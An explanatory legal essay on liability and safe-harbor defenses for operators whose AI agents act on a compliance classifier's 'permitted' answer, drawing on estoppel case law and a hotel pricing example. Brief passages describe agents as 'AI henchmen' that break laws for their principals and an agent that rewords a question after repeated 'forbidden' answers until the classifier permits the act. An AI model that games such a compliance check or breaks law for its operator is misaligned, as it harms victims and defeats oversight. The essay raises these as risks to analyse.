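# Safe harbor for AI agents that act on a classifier's "permitted" answer

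## What happens when a "permitted" answer turns out to be wrong

A legal safe harbor is a rule, fixed in advance, that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from some or all liability. Copyright and securities law both have well-known ones. A newer question is whether the law should offer one to people who use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying, pricing or filing on someone's behalf. An agent can first consult a classifier, a language model that reads a description of a planned act and answers whether the rules permit or forbid it. Sometimes the classifier will answer "permitted", the agent will go ahead, and a court will later hold that the rules forbade the act. Hardly any law addresses classifiers by name, so lawyers have to work out who bears the consequences from older rules about people who relied on wrong advice and from a handful of recent cases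 about AI agents.

### The sequence and the parties

An AI agent plans an act and describes it to a classifier, which answers "permitted" or "forbidden". The agent then acts or refrains. Perhaps years later, a court, regulator or other recognized body decides whether the act was lawful, and that decision is the authoritative judgment.

The querying agent is the AI system that asks the classifier whether an act is permitted. The operator is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the classifier provider is the public body or company that runs the classifier. If the act does harm, there is also a victim and usually an enforcer, such as a prosecutor or a regulator. One body can fill two of these roles. For example, a competition authority that runs a classifier might also bring a case over an act that the classifier approved.

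Suppose a hotel lets an AI agent set its room rates, and a rule forbids hotels to set rates using rivals' non-public data. A data vendor offers the hotel a feed of citywide demand figures. The agent describes the plan to a classifier, gets the answer "permitted", and uses the feed to price rooms all summer. The next year, a court finds that the feed contained rivals' unpublished bookings and rules against the hotel, whose pricing harmed the guests who overpaid. The agent's description may or may not have mentioned those bookings.

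The example uses an invented rule because the real one is unsettled in the United States. On July 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through a common pricing algorithm. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had upheld the dismissal of a complaint about Las Vegas hotels. The outcome seems to depend largely on the data. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* highlights the allegation that the software pooled confidential information. The hotels had also argued that they kept the final say over their prices, but the Third Circuit did not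 accept this as an answer to the claim (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

Even a clear rule about data leaves hard cases. In litigation over apartment rents, a July judgment document from the Justice Department (2026) defines "competitively sensitive information" to include property-specific data from which someone could reasonably work out rents, supply or demand. The definition covers past and present data, and data that reveal these things only when combined with figures from other properties. A feed of averages that looks harmless might or might not meet a definition like this.

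### Four outcomes, and how often each occurs

A classifier's answer can be wrong in two ways. A false permit is a "permitted" answer about an act later judged forbidden, and a false prohibition is a "forbidden" answer about an act that was allowed.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 plans like the hotel's to the classifier, the rule forbids 100 of them, and it eventually becomes known which ones. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly permits 5% of the forbidden plans and wrongly prohibits 4% of the lawful ones. These figures are invented.

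| | Act in fact lawful (900) | Act in fact forbidden (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "permitted" (869) | Correct permit: 864 | False permit: 5 |
| Answer "forbidden" (131) | False prohibition: 36 | Correct prohibition: 95 |

The classifier permits 869 acts, and the rule forbids 5 of these, or about 0.6%. In general, if *p* is the share of forbidden acts among those submitted, *a* the rate at which the classifier wrongly permits forbidden acts, and *b* the rate at which it wrongly prohibits lawful ones, then the chance that a permitted act is really forbidden is

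*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)) = 0.005 / 0.869 ≈ 0.6%.

This is far below the 5% error rate on forbidden acts because most of the acts were lawful. If the rule forbade half of the 1,000, the same classifier would issue 505 permits, 25 of them false, and the figure would rise to about 5%. How far an operator can trust a "permitted" answer therefore depends on both the classifier's error rates and the share of proposed acts that are forbidden.

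The example has 36 false prohibitions and 5 false permits, but the false prohibitions leave almost no evidence. The agent refrains, the hotel earns a little less than it lawfully could, and no case reaches a court. False permits produce victims and lawsuits, so they will probably dominate any argument about whether the classifier works.

### What protection could take away

An operator might seek protection through a reliance defense, because it acted on someone else's statement that the act was lawful, or through a safe harbor, because it met the safe harbor's conditions. A single unlawful act can have four different consequences, so in either case one has to ask which of them the protection covers.

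Criminal punishment is the most serious possible consequence of a wrong "permitted" answer. It carries blame as well as a fine or a prison term, and it usually depends on what the defendant knew or intended, so sincerely asking beforehand seems relevant. Civil penalties are sums a defendant pays to the state without a criminal conviction, and a legislature can impose them for the violation alone, whatever the defendant knew or intended.

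Another consequence is a duty to stop the act and, where possible, undo its effects. This was almost the only consequence in the American case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The deal that the Justice Department announced in November 2025 required RealPage, among other things, to stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive information, remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025).

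Finally, damages go to the victim. In American antitrust cases they can be three times the loss, and A&O Shearman names these treble damages as a risk for companies whose pricing software pools confidential data. A third of such an award compensates the victim, such as a hotel guest, and the other two-thirds is meant to punish and deter. A legislature could therefore remove that two-thirds for an operator who had asked a classifier, and the guest would still be fully compensated.

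These differences affect how a safe harbor should be designed. Excusing the hotel from a criminal fine costs its guests nothing, but if the safe harbor also excuses it from paying damages, the guests bear the loss unless someone else compensates them. It is hard to see a reason to excuse the hotel from the duty to stop, because nobody is still relying on the classifier's answer after the authoritative judgment.

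### Why the operator normally answers today

An AI agent owns no money and cannot serve a sentence, and courts have mostly treated it as the tool of whoever uses it. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued the maker of a browser whose AI assistant can shop on websites for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking statute, and won a preliminary injunction in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it on August 4, 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically correct. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026)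 reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

If the same reasoning applied to the hotel, the hotel would be considered to have set the rates, and it could at most cite what its agent learned from the classifier as a defense. But the ruling gives only weak support for a general rule. The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, limited their holding to the one type of claim before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

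California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted in 2025 and effective January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It leaves other defenses available, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The hotel therefore could not escape liability by blaming its agent. The section does not settle whether the hotel could point to the classifier's answer, because a reliance defense concerns what the hotel had reason to believe and does not deny that the hotel acted. Under the state's older rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated when it considered the bill, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their failure to use ordinary care. The hotel could at least argue that asking the classifier first was ordinary care. The classifier provider is also a developer or user of AI, so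 it could not blame the AI either.

Air Canada lost a case in Canada after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then withdrew. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) generalizes from the case, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organization that deploys them.

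The operator is normally liable, but others can be too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against the maker of software that screens job applicants, on the theory that the maker acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads the case as a sign that AI vendors may be liable alongside the businesses that deploy their products. The firm also points to ratification, a doctrine that can make a business answerable for something its agent did without permission, if the business finds out and keeps the proceeds. A hotel that learned where its feed came from and kept the summer's extra revenue would risk liability on that ground, regardless of what its agent had asked beforehand.

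Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House would rather keep AI safe through lawsuits than through new rules, but that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that go rogue. Liability changes behavior only if the liable party can influence what happens. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual ways of managing a human agent, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents that act very fast, at great scale, and for reasons nobody can interpret. For example, an operator may never see the description that its agent sent to the classifier.

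### Agents with legal duties of their own

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes a larger change. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. Such an agent would be a "legal actor", which means the law would attribute actions to the agent itself and judge them against the agent's duties. The law would not need to grant the agent any rights or legal personhood. The article points out that the law already separates rights from duties in the opposite way, since children have rights but fewer duties than adults.

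The argument rests on a difference between current AI systems and ordinary tools, which is that the systems can read laws and adjust their conduct to them, at least to a degree. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect a coming murder and retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

One objection is that many legal duties depend on intent, which machines lack. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may be largely a disposition to pursue some end and avoid what frustrates it, which a machine could have. They add that courts could impute mental states in whichever way best protects people, without settling whether machines really have them. Critics have also charged that talk of duties for AI lets companies escape responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to remain accountable, and their scheme would make this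 easier in one respect. The doctrine of *respondeat superior* makes an employer liable for an employee's torts, so it applies only if the employee has committed one. To hold the hotel liable under it, a court would have to call the agent's conduct tortious, which is awkward if the agent owes nobody any duty.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss sanctions aimed at "AI henchmen", agents that will break the law whenever doing so serves their principal. These include tort damages, punitive damages where a developer was reckless, civil sanctions even where no harm results, and rules that let a human counterparty escape a contract. An agent that asks a classifier first and obeys the answer looks like the opposite of a henchman. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues expect that even law-following agents will occasionally break the law, and they set aside as a separate question who should be liable when that happens.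 That unanswered question covers cases where a classifier wrongly permits an illegal action.

They also leave open how an agent should decide what the law requires. If it trusts its own reading, it may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. If it predicts how a court would rule, it has little to go on for the many rules binding government that never come before a court. Someone must also be able to tell a good-faith effort to follow the law from a rationalization. A classifier that the operator does not control could help with this, because the exchange leaves a dated record of what the agent asked and was told before it acted.

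### For and against protecting the operator

The first argument for protection is fairness. The hotel checked first and would have held back if the answer had been "forbidden", which is presumably what a legislature would want hotels to do. Punishing it the same way as a hotel that never asked seems harsh, especially if the state ran the classifier. In the running example, agents would break the rule 100 times if they went ahead with all 1,000 plans, but 5 times if they followed the classifier.

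A second argument is that people can follow a rule only if they can find out beforehand what it requires. In the Perplexity case, the judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent, and they invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. In comments printed with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman raised a related concern that private barriers on websites might expose people to serious liability by accident unless they checked whether they were allowed to visit every service they used. Agents with access to a classifier could easily do that checking, but it would settle little if the classifier's answer carried no legal weight.

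One objection to the argument from fairness is that the guest who overpaid took no part in the exchange between agent and classifier and did not benefit from it. This objection applies much more to damages than to punishment, whereas the argument from fairness is strongest for punishment, so the two conflict less than they first appear to. A legislature could accept both by removing the penalties but still requiring compensation.

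The other objection is harder to meet by splitting the consequences. If a "permitted" answer gives protection, the classifier's answer in practice overrides the law as courts would read it whenever the two differ. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a principle from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that people should not generally be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. A safe harbor would violate this principle if a human manager who got the same wrong answer from a human adviser would not be protected.

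Wrong "permitted" answers do more harm when many agents rely on the same classifier. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge's reading of the law could come to govern every law-following agent at once, and a widely used classifier raises the same concern. Five false permits about five unrelated data feeds might do little damage. But hotels in one city are likely to ask about the same feed, and a classifier given similar descriptions will tend to give them all the same answer. If that answer is a false permit, five competitors will be pricing from each other's bookings in the same summer, which the rule was meant to prevent.

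## The criminal defense of relying on an official statement of the law

American courts already accept one reliance defense against criminal punishment, for defendants whom the government itself told that their act was lawful. Courts usually call it entrapment by estoppel, but the name fits poorly because the defense requires no trap and does not hold the government to its mistake in future, as a true estoppel would. *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision* (Chin, Fontaine and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a woman on probation who is wrongly told by an official that she may own a gun. The defense protects her from conviction for having the gun before she learns the truth, but after that she must obey the law.

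### Ignorance of the law

Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. This rule arose when most crimes were plain moral wrongs such as robbery and murder, and few people who committed them could say they had thought their acts were legitimate. Many courts later applied the rule to technical offenses, even when the defendant had asked an official first. In 1949 a Maryland court upheld a minister's conviction for advertising that he performed weddings. He said the local prosecutor had told him his sign was legal, but the court held that such advice is no excuse.

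Other courts found this too harsh. In Missouri, a prison warden handed a man named White his pardon papers on release. Election officials saw the papers and told White he could vote, and after he did, the state convicted him of voting illegally. The state supreme court reversed the conviction in 1911, remarking that even trained judges often have great difficulty saying what the law is.

Defenders of the general rule argue that courts cannot easily check whether a defendant was ignorant of the law, that excusing ignorance would reward people for not finding out, and that legal rules need a meaning that does not depend on what each person believes. Chin and colleagues, following the law professor John Parry, reply that these arguments are no longer persuasive when the mistake came from an official. A court can then look at what the official said instead of guessing at the defendant's state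 of mind, and the defense encourages people to ask what the law is. They add that without the defense, a corrupt government could tell its opponents that something was legal and then imprison them for doing it.

### Three Supreme Court cases

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the defense a constitutional basis in *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). A commission of Ohio legislators questioning four people about subversive activities led them to believe that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and they refused. But an Ohio statute gave such witnesses immunity from prosecution, so they had no right to stay silent. Ohio's highest court upheld their convictions because it presumed that they knew the state's law. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State" and reversed the convictions, except for one on which the justices split evenly. Wohlford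 points out in *A Defense by Any Other Name* (2013) that the Court did not find that the commission's chairman had meant to deceive anyone. An honest mistake was enough, which matters for classifiers because most false permits will be unintentional.

The next case, *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), concerned a vague word in a state law that forbade picketing "near" a courthouse. In 1961 a civil rights leader named Cox led about 2,000 people to a courthouse in Baton Rouge to protest the arrest of 23 students. The police chief told Cox to keep to the far side of the street, 101 feet from the courthouse steps, and Cox did. He still received the maximum sentence of a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The majority reasoned that a word like "near" leaves some interpretation to the officials on the spot, that demonstrators will naturally rely on that interpretation,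 and that the state should want them to.

The opinion adds that if Cox had picked the same spot on his own, "quite different considerations" would have applied. So if two people did the same thing in the same place, only the one with official permission would have this defense. Justice Black dissented, partly because he thought a police chief cannot authorize violations of state criminal law.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company claimed it had relied on a published regulation. An 1899 statute banned dumping refuse in navigable rivers, but the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long read it as covering only refuse that affects navigation. The company discharged industrial waste into the Monongahela River in August 1970, and the trial court fined it $10,000 without letting it present evidence that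 it had relied on the Corps's reading.

That reading was wrong, because the Supreme Court had held in 1966 that the statute covered pollutants generally. The Corps had kept its narrower view anyway. The justices still ruled that the company had a right to look to the Corps for guidance, and they sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the company had relied on the regulations and whether that reliance was reasonable. Two justices would have reinstated the conviction because they thought the 1966 decision had made the law absolutely clear.

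Chin and colleagues infer from the majority's ruling that private citizens need not know the law better than officials do. If so, an operator would not have to check an agency classifier's answers against the case law. Their inference seems a fair reading of the outcome. But the Court expressly left open whether the company's reliance was reasonable, so the inference is less secure for a large firm with its own lawyers.

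### The five elements and who must prove them

Lower courts have since turned these cases into a test. The version in the Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment by Estoppel Defense*, a model instruction for juries in federal criminal trials, has five elements:

1. An authorized official or agent of the federal government had the power to give the advice.
2. That person knew of all the relevant historical facts.
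3. That person affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was permissible.
4. The defendant relied on this false information.
5. The reliance was reasonable.

The defendant must prove each of these by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. According to the commentary to the instruction, no Ninth Circuit decision clearly settles who bears the burden of proof, and the drafters borrowed this rule from a similar defense for people who claim the government authorized their acts. Courts elsewhere differ. Nebraska's highest court, for example, requires the state to disprove the defense beyond a reasonable doubt.

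A defendant can succeed with this defense even if the prosecution has proved every part of the crime. Because the defense depends mainly on what the government did, federal courts allow it even for strict liability offenses, which require no guilty state of mind. North Dakota's courts do not allow it for those offenses.

Suppose that breaking the invented rule against pricing with rivals' non-public data is a federal crime, and that prosecutors charge the hotel. The hotel's agent might have asked a classifier run by the federal agency that enforces the rule, one run by a software company under that agency's license, or a private product with no official connection. None of the leading cases involved a model's answer, so how a court would treat each classifier can only be inferred.

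### Whether the answer came from the government

The agency's own classifier is the most likely to satisfy the first element. The chemical company had relied on published regulations, and the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that their "designed purpose was to guide persons" about what the statute required. An agency that puts a classifier online for businesses to consult presumably has the same purpose. A prosecutor could reply that officials wrote and adopted the regulations, but perhaps nobody at the agency read the answer the hotel's agent received.

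Alaska's courts have a rule that would help this prosecutor. They accept a formal interpretation from the chief enforcement officer or agency but not "extemporaneous legal advice" from a subordinate, and a model's reply to a single question looks rather extemporaneous. Chin and colleagues argue that this rule conflicts with Cox's case, where a police chief's casual instruction about where to stand was sufficient. They seem to be right, and a defendant could probably rely on an agency's classifier, especially if the agency had announced that the classifier's answers were official.

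Most courts, including the Ninth Circuit, also require the advice to come from the government that is prosecuting. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, only federal advice counts in a federal prosecution, so a "permitted" answer from a state agency's classifier would not help the hotel. Many business decisions fall under both state and federal law, so an agent may need an answer from each government.

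An official of the right government may still lack authority over the law in question. Maria Chacon sat on the city council of Bell Gardens, California, and wanted to become city manager. According to her lawyers, the city attorney told her that this would be lawful, urged her to take the job and drafted her contract. Prosecutors charged her under a state conflict-of-interest statute. In *People v. Chacon* (2007), the Supreme Court of California barred her from using the defense. It reasoned that the city attorney could interpret the statute, as any lawyer can, but had no power to administer or enforce it. The defense would fail for the same reason if the hotel's agent relied on a city's general help chatbot for advice about a pricing rule that another body enforces.

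The Supreme Court of California also reasoned that the council could dismiss the city attorney at will, so a council member could obtain immunity by pressing an employee for the advice she wanted. An operator that can configure a classifier, or threaten to stop paying for it, has similar influence over its answers. In an earlier federal case, by contrast, an appeals court allowed the defense for an Air Force colonel who had consulted the ethics officer specifically assigned to prevent conflicts of interest.

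Courts also disagree about whether the defense covers reliance on officials who appear to have authority but lack it. The federal appeals court in New York accepts apparent authority, because even a trained lawyer may find it extraordinarily hard to tell who is empowered to give permission. Chin and colleagues add that no official has actual authority to permit a crime, so requiring it strictly would leave almost nobody with a defense. Two other appeals courts have suggested that they require actual authority, though in cases where the advice had not come from a federal official. Accepting apparent authority would help a hotel whose AI agent had consulted a tool on the agency's website that the agency never meant for legal questions. But if the agency publishes a list of its authorized classifiers, an AI agent can check it instantly, and the hotel could hardly claim that the tool had appeared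 to be authorized.

### Licensed companies and the gun dealer cases

A private company can sometimes speak for the government. In *United States v. Tallmadge* (1987), the Ninth Circuit held that the government had made licensed gun dealers its agents for gathering and giving out information about buying firearms. A buyer may therefore rely on what a dealer says if the dealer knows the relevant facts.

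The defense succeeded in *United States v. Batterjee* (2004). As Wohlford recounts, Batterjee was in the United States on a work visa when he acquired a pistol through a Phoenix gun store in 2001. A 1998 change in the law had made it illegal for him to possess one, but nobody had updated the official buyers' form. Batterjee stated his immigration status correctly, the FBI ran its background check, and the dealer told him that the purchase was legal. The trial court convicted him, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. A licensed classifier could easily cause the same kind of error if its maker kept using an official text that the legislature had since amended.

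At least five other federal appeals courts reject this extension. One reasoned that a license to sell guns does not turn a private dealer into a government official, and another held that *Tallmadge* extends *Cox* and *Raley* too far. The hotel's defense would therefore be much stronger in Arizona than in most of the country.

The defense would also depend heavily on what the license says. The Ninth Circuit requires the federal government to have given its agent authority "to render such advice". A license that appoints the company to tell businesses what the pricing rule allows might meet this requirement. A certificate that the classifier passed an accuracy test probably would not, because it confirms the product's test result without delegating any authority to the company.

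Relying on a purely private classifier does not meet the first element. In *Chacon* the Supreme Court of California noted that citizens cannot use a private lawyer's wrong advice as a defense to crimes of general intent, which require that the defendant meant to do the act, but not that they knew it was illegal. It is hard to see why relying on private software should be a better defense. The defense exists because it is unfair for a government to punish what it had approved, and here the government had approved nothing, even though a hotel that paid for a good private classifier could have been just as careful as one that used the agency's.

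### What the classifier knew and what it answered

A court could avoid deciding whether a model "knows" facts by asking whether the agent submitted all the relevant facts through the channel the agency provided. If the hotel's agent left out that the feed contained rivals' unpublished bookings, the second element would fail whichever classifier it had used. Published regulations fit this element awkwardly, since an agency issues them without knowing any one company's facts. A classifier is closer to an official consulted in person, because it assesses one described plan.

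The third element requires an affirmative statement. In *United States v. Lynch* (2018), the operator of a marijuana dispensary said a federal official had told him the matter was "up to the cities and counties to decide". The Ninth Circuit held that a vague or contradictory statement is not enough, and it rejected the defense because this one was too vague. A classifier's answer of "permitted" meets this standard better than many human officials' statements would.

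A probability score such as "94% likely to be permitted" is a prediction that explicitly allows a 6% chance that the act is a crime. A court that follows *Lynch* would probably not treat it as an assurance that the conduct is lawful, and the score would also give the operator a reason to inquire further. The hotel could rightly object that every legal opinion carries some chance of error and that the score merely states it. But the defense protects people whom the government told they could go ahead, and someone given only a probability still has to decide whether to act.

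Many classifiers compute a score internally and output only "permitted" if the score is above some threshold. The operator should be able to rely on that answer. In Cox's case, the police chief testified that he had not really intended to give permission, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave this no weight because he had never told anyone. By analogy, a borderline score should not count against an operator who could not have seen it. If the classifier sent the agent both the answer and the score, the result is less certain, even if no human at the hotel looked at either.

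A hedged answer must be read as a whole. In *Raley* and *Cox*, the Court accepted implied assurances and did not require a formal declaration that the conduct was lawful. So "this appears to be permitted" might be enough from an agency's classifier, depending on the rest of the answer. "This may be permitted, but consult a lawyer" almost certainly is not enough. A conditional answer, such as "permitted if the feed contains no unpublished bookings", is clear, but it does not permit anything the hotel did, because the feed contained unpublished bookings.

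### Actual and reasonable reliance

The fourth element, reliance, is a question of fact. The instruction requires that the defendant relied on the answer, but the agent received it and acted on it, perhaps without any manager knowing. The chemical company's case shows that a corporation can raise the defense, and a corporation always relies through someone or something. A hotel that set up its agent to use a data feed only after a "permitted" answer could prove this with its settings and logs, which would be better evidence than most human defendants have. The same logs would defeat the defense if they showed that the agent had started using the feed before it asked, or regularly ignored "forbidden" answers.

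For the fifth element, the Ninth Circuit asks whether someone "sincerely desirous of obeying the law" would have believed the advice, without being on notice of any reason to check it. Wohlford traces the wording to a 1970 case about a man who refused to join the army and said that his draft board had misled him into dropping his claim to be a conscientious objector. The judges decided that he did not meet the test.

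Whether reliance is reasonable depends on the situation as well as the adviser. Batterjee's reliance was reasonable partly because his case involved the overlap of immigration law and criminal law, and he had no reason to doubt the dealer. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Cox* that telling demonstrators where to stand is "a far cry" from allowing murder or robbery. Reliance on a classifier is therefore easiest to defend for technical rules, such as the one about pricing data, and would be unreasonable for a crime like robbery.

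An operator can also lose the defense through its own conduct. A hotel manager who had read an email describing the feed as "what the other hotels have booked" would be on notice, whatever the classifier answered. An agent would also be on notice if it received three "forbidden" answers and kept rewording its question until it got a "permitted" one. Under the instruction, jurors should also consider how closely the defendant followed the official's instructions, so an agent that strays from the plan it described weakens its operator's case. These cases offer little help with the harder question of how accurate the classifier itself must be.

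### The Model Penal Code

A second version of the defense comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal legislation that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, completed in 1962. Section 2.04(3)(b) protects a person who acts "in reasonable reliance upon an official statement of the law" that later proves invalid or erroneous. The statement must appear in a statute or other enactment; a judicial decision, opinion or judgment; an administrative order or grant of permission; or an official interpretation by the public officer or body legally responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in question. By 2014, nine states had enacted the provision largely as written and another nine had enacted it with changes.

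Chin and colleagues regard these statutes as a trap, because lawyers who plead the statute and forget the Constitution can lose cases they might have won. In their view, the statutory defense never protects anyone whom the Constitution would not, and it often protects fewer people. Colorado, New Hampshire, Texas and Utah require the official's statement to be in writing. Other states accept advice only from particular officials, or only from those with actual authority. In Utah, a bail bondsman who relied on the statute lost because a prosecutor had advised him orally. The same court allowed the owners of another business, who relied on the Constitution, to argue their case on the basis of oral advice.

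Their argument is strongest against the writing requirement, since Raley and Cox had both relied on spoken advice. It is weaker for statements to which the Supreme Court has not applied the defense, such as those by trial judges. Some states seem to reject the defense altogether. A sheriff's deputy in Wyoming told a man with a felony record that he could own a muzzle-loading rifle, and the state's highest court called the man's inquiry "simply irrelevant". A Virginia court reversed a conviction on nearly identical facts because the defendant had relied on his probation officer.

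A classifier easily satisfies a writing requirement, but the other requirements are harder to meet. Texas requires either a written order or grant of permission by the responsible agency, or a written interpretation by a court or a responsible "public official", and an answer that no official has read may be neither. The Model Penal Code's wording suits an agency's classifier better, because it accepts the official interpretation of a "body" as well as of an officer. It would cover a licensed company only if the law had made that company responsible for interpreting the rule. A legislature could remove the doubt by declaring that a named classifier's answers are official interpretations. Chin and colleagues propose a more general change, adding that the defense also applies wherever the Constitution requires it. Until a state makes one of these changes, a hotel that relied on an agency's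 classifier should plead the constitutional defense, and the statutory defense only as an alternative.

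## Estoppel against the government and automated official guidance

A hotel that relied on an agency's classifier might escape a criminal conviction and still face a civil penalty, or a demand to repay public money, over the same act. It would need ordinary estoppel to defend against those claims. This doctrine stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else reasonably relied on. American courts routinely apply it to private parties but almost never to the government.

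### The ordinary rule and the exception for government

Suppose a data vendor assures the hotel that one license covers all five of its buildings. The hotel connects all five, and the vendor then sues for unlicensed use in four of them. The hotel can plead estoppel if the vendor's assurance was definite, the hotel reasonably relied on it, and the hotel would be worse off if the vendor could now take it back. The hotel does not have to prove that the vendor lied.

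If a federal agency had given the assurance, the hotel would probably lose. According to *209. Estoppel*, an archived page from a U.S. Department of Justice civil manual, the general rule is that the federal government cannot be estopped from enforcing public laws, even if hardship results. The Supreme Court has never held the government estopped, though it has several times declined to decide whether serious "affirmative misconduct" by officials would justify estoppel. Some lower courts responded by looking for a case that would. By 1990, the Supreme Court had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

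### Wheat, home health care and a disability pension

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) concerned Idaho farmers who applied for federal crop insurance in March 1945. They told the government insurance corporation's local committee that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. A regulation published the month before excluded such reseeded wheat, but the committee, like the farmers, apparently didn't know about it. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the corporation refused to pay.

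The justices sided with the corporation, five to four. The majority assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding his authority, even if the official does not know the limits of that authority. It also held that publishing a regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of regulations, counts as notice to everyone. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that a farmer who read that "voluminous and dull publication" would never have time to plant any crops.

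In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a nonprofit provider of home health care relied on wrong advice from Travelers, a private insurer that handled payments for Medicare, the federal health insurance program. The provider had hired staff with a federal job-training grant, and it asked Travelers whether Medicare would also reimburse their salaries. A Travelers manager said yes orally, and the provider got the same answer when it asked again. It collected $71,480 this way over three years and greatly expanded its services. Travelers should have referred the question to the federal health department. When it finally did, the department said no, and Travelers demanded the money back.

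In *Heckler* the justices again refused to say that the government can never be estopped, citing citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. But they held that the provider could not have estopped even a private party. It had lost only money it should never have received, and its reliance was unreasonable because the advice was oral and the provider knew that Travelers merely passed policy questions on to the government. A licensed classifier company with no power to settle such questions would be in Travelers' position.

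Charles Richmond, the claimant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), was a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight who received a federal disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. The annuity would stop if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job in one year. Before Congress changed the rule in 1982, the limit applied only after two consecutive years at that level. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much overtime he could work. The specialist described the old rule and gave him an official form that still contained it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993.

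Seven justices ruled against Richmond. Six of them relied on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only under a law passed by Congress. The statute denied Richmond these benefits, so no court could order the government to pay them. The six reasoned that if mistaken advice could create a right to payment, officials who disliked a restriction could cancel it by telling people that it did not apply. They also predicted endless litigation over "both real and imagined claims of misinformation". They expected agencies to protect themselves by giving less advice, which would most hurt people who could not afford a lawyer.

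Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the Appropriations Clause argument irrelevant, because Congress had already appropriated money for the annuity program as a whole. Justices Marshall and Brennan dissented. They would have made the government bear the cost of its error, and they pointed out that courts had been entertaining such claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on the Treasury.

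### Whether exact records change the argument

What a classifier told someone is much easier to prove if it logs every question and answer, because a court can check a claim of misinformation against the log. The objection to oral advice in *Heckler* is also much weaker here. The justices preferred written advice because writing makes the author reflect and lets others review the result. No official reflects on a classifier's individual answers, but an agency can review thousands of them, which it could hardly do with telephone calls.

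Logs help less with the risk of collusion. As early as 1813 the Supreme Court refused to bind the government by an official's mistaken statements, partly because officials and claimants might conspire. A claimant cannot bribe a classifier, but can reword a question until the classifier answers "permitted". The people who configure the classifier are a greater concern. An administration that wanted to use official advice to evade a statute once needed many staff to cooperate, but now it might need to change only one instruction. The log would show the change afterwards, but if the answers were binding, Congress would already have lost control of the money.

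The constitutional argument about public money does not depend on proof of what the claimant was told. Richmond lost even though the government never disputed what the Navy specialist had told him. If a hotel's agent gets a wrong answer from a classifier that the hotel qualifies for a federal grant, even a perfect record of the exchange will not entitle the hotel to the grant.

A civil penalty is different because the hotel is asking to keep its own money. In a separate opinion in *Richmond*, Justice White contrasted Richmond's claim with that of a chemical company that had relied on the Army Corps of Engineers. The company wanted to stop the government from using a discretionary power, while Richmond wanted a court to make officials violate a statute. If the law lets an agency choose whether to seek a penalty, the hotel's request resembles the company's. The U.S. Department of Justice, however,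 maintains that the rule against estoppel applies whether or not the Treasury would lose money. The Supreme Court has neither granted nor ruled out the kind of relief the hotel would be seeking.

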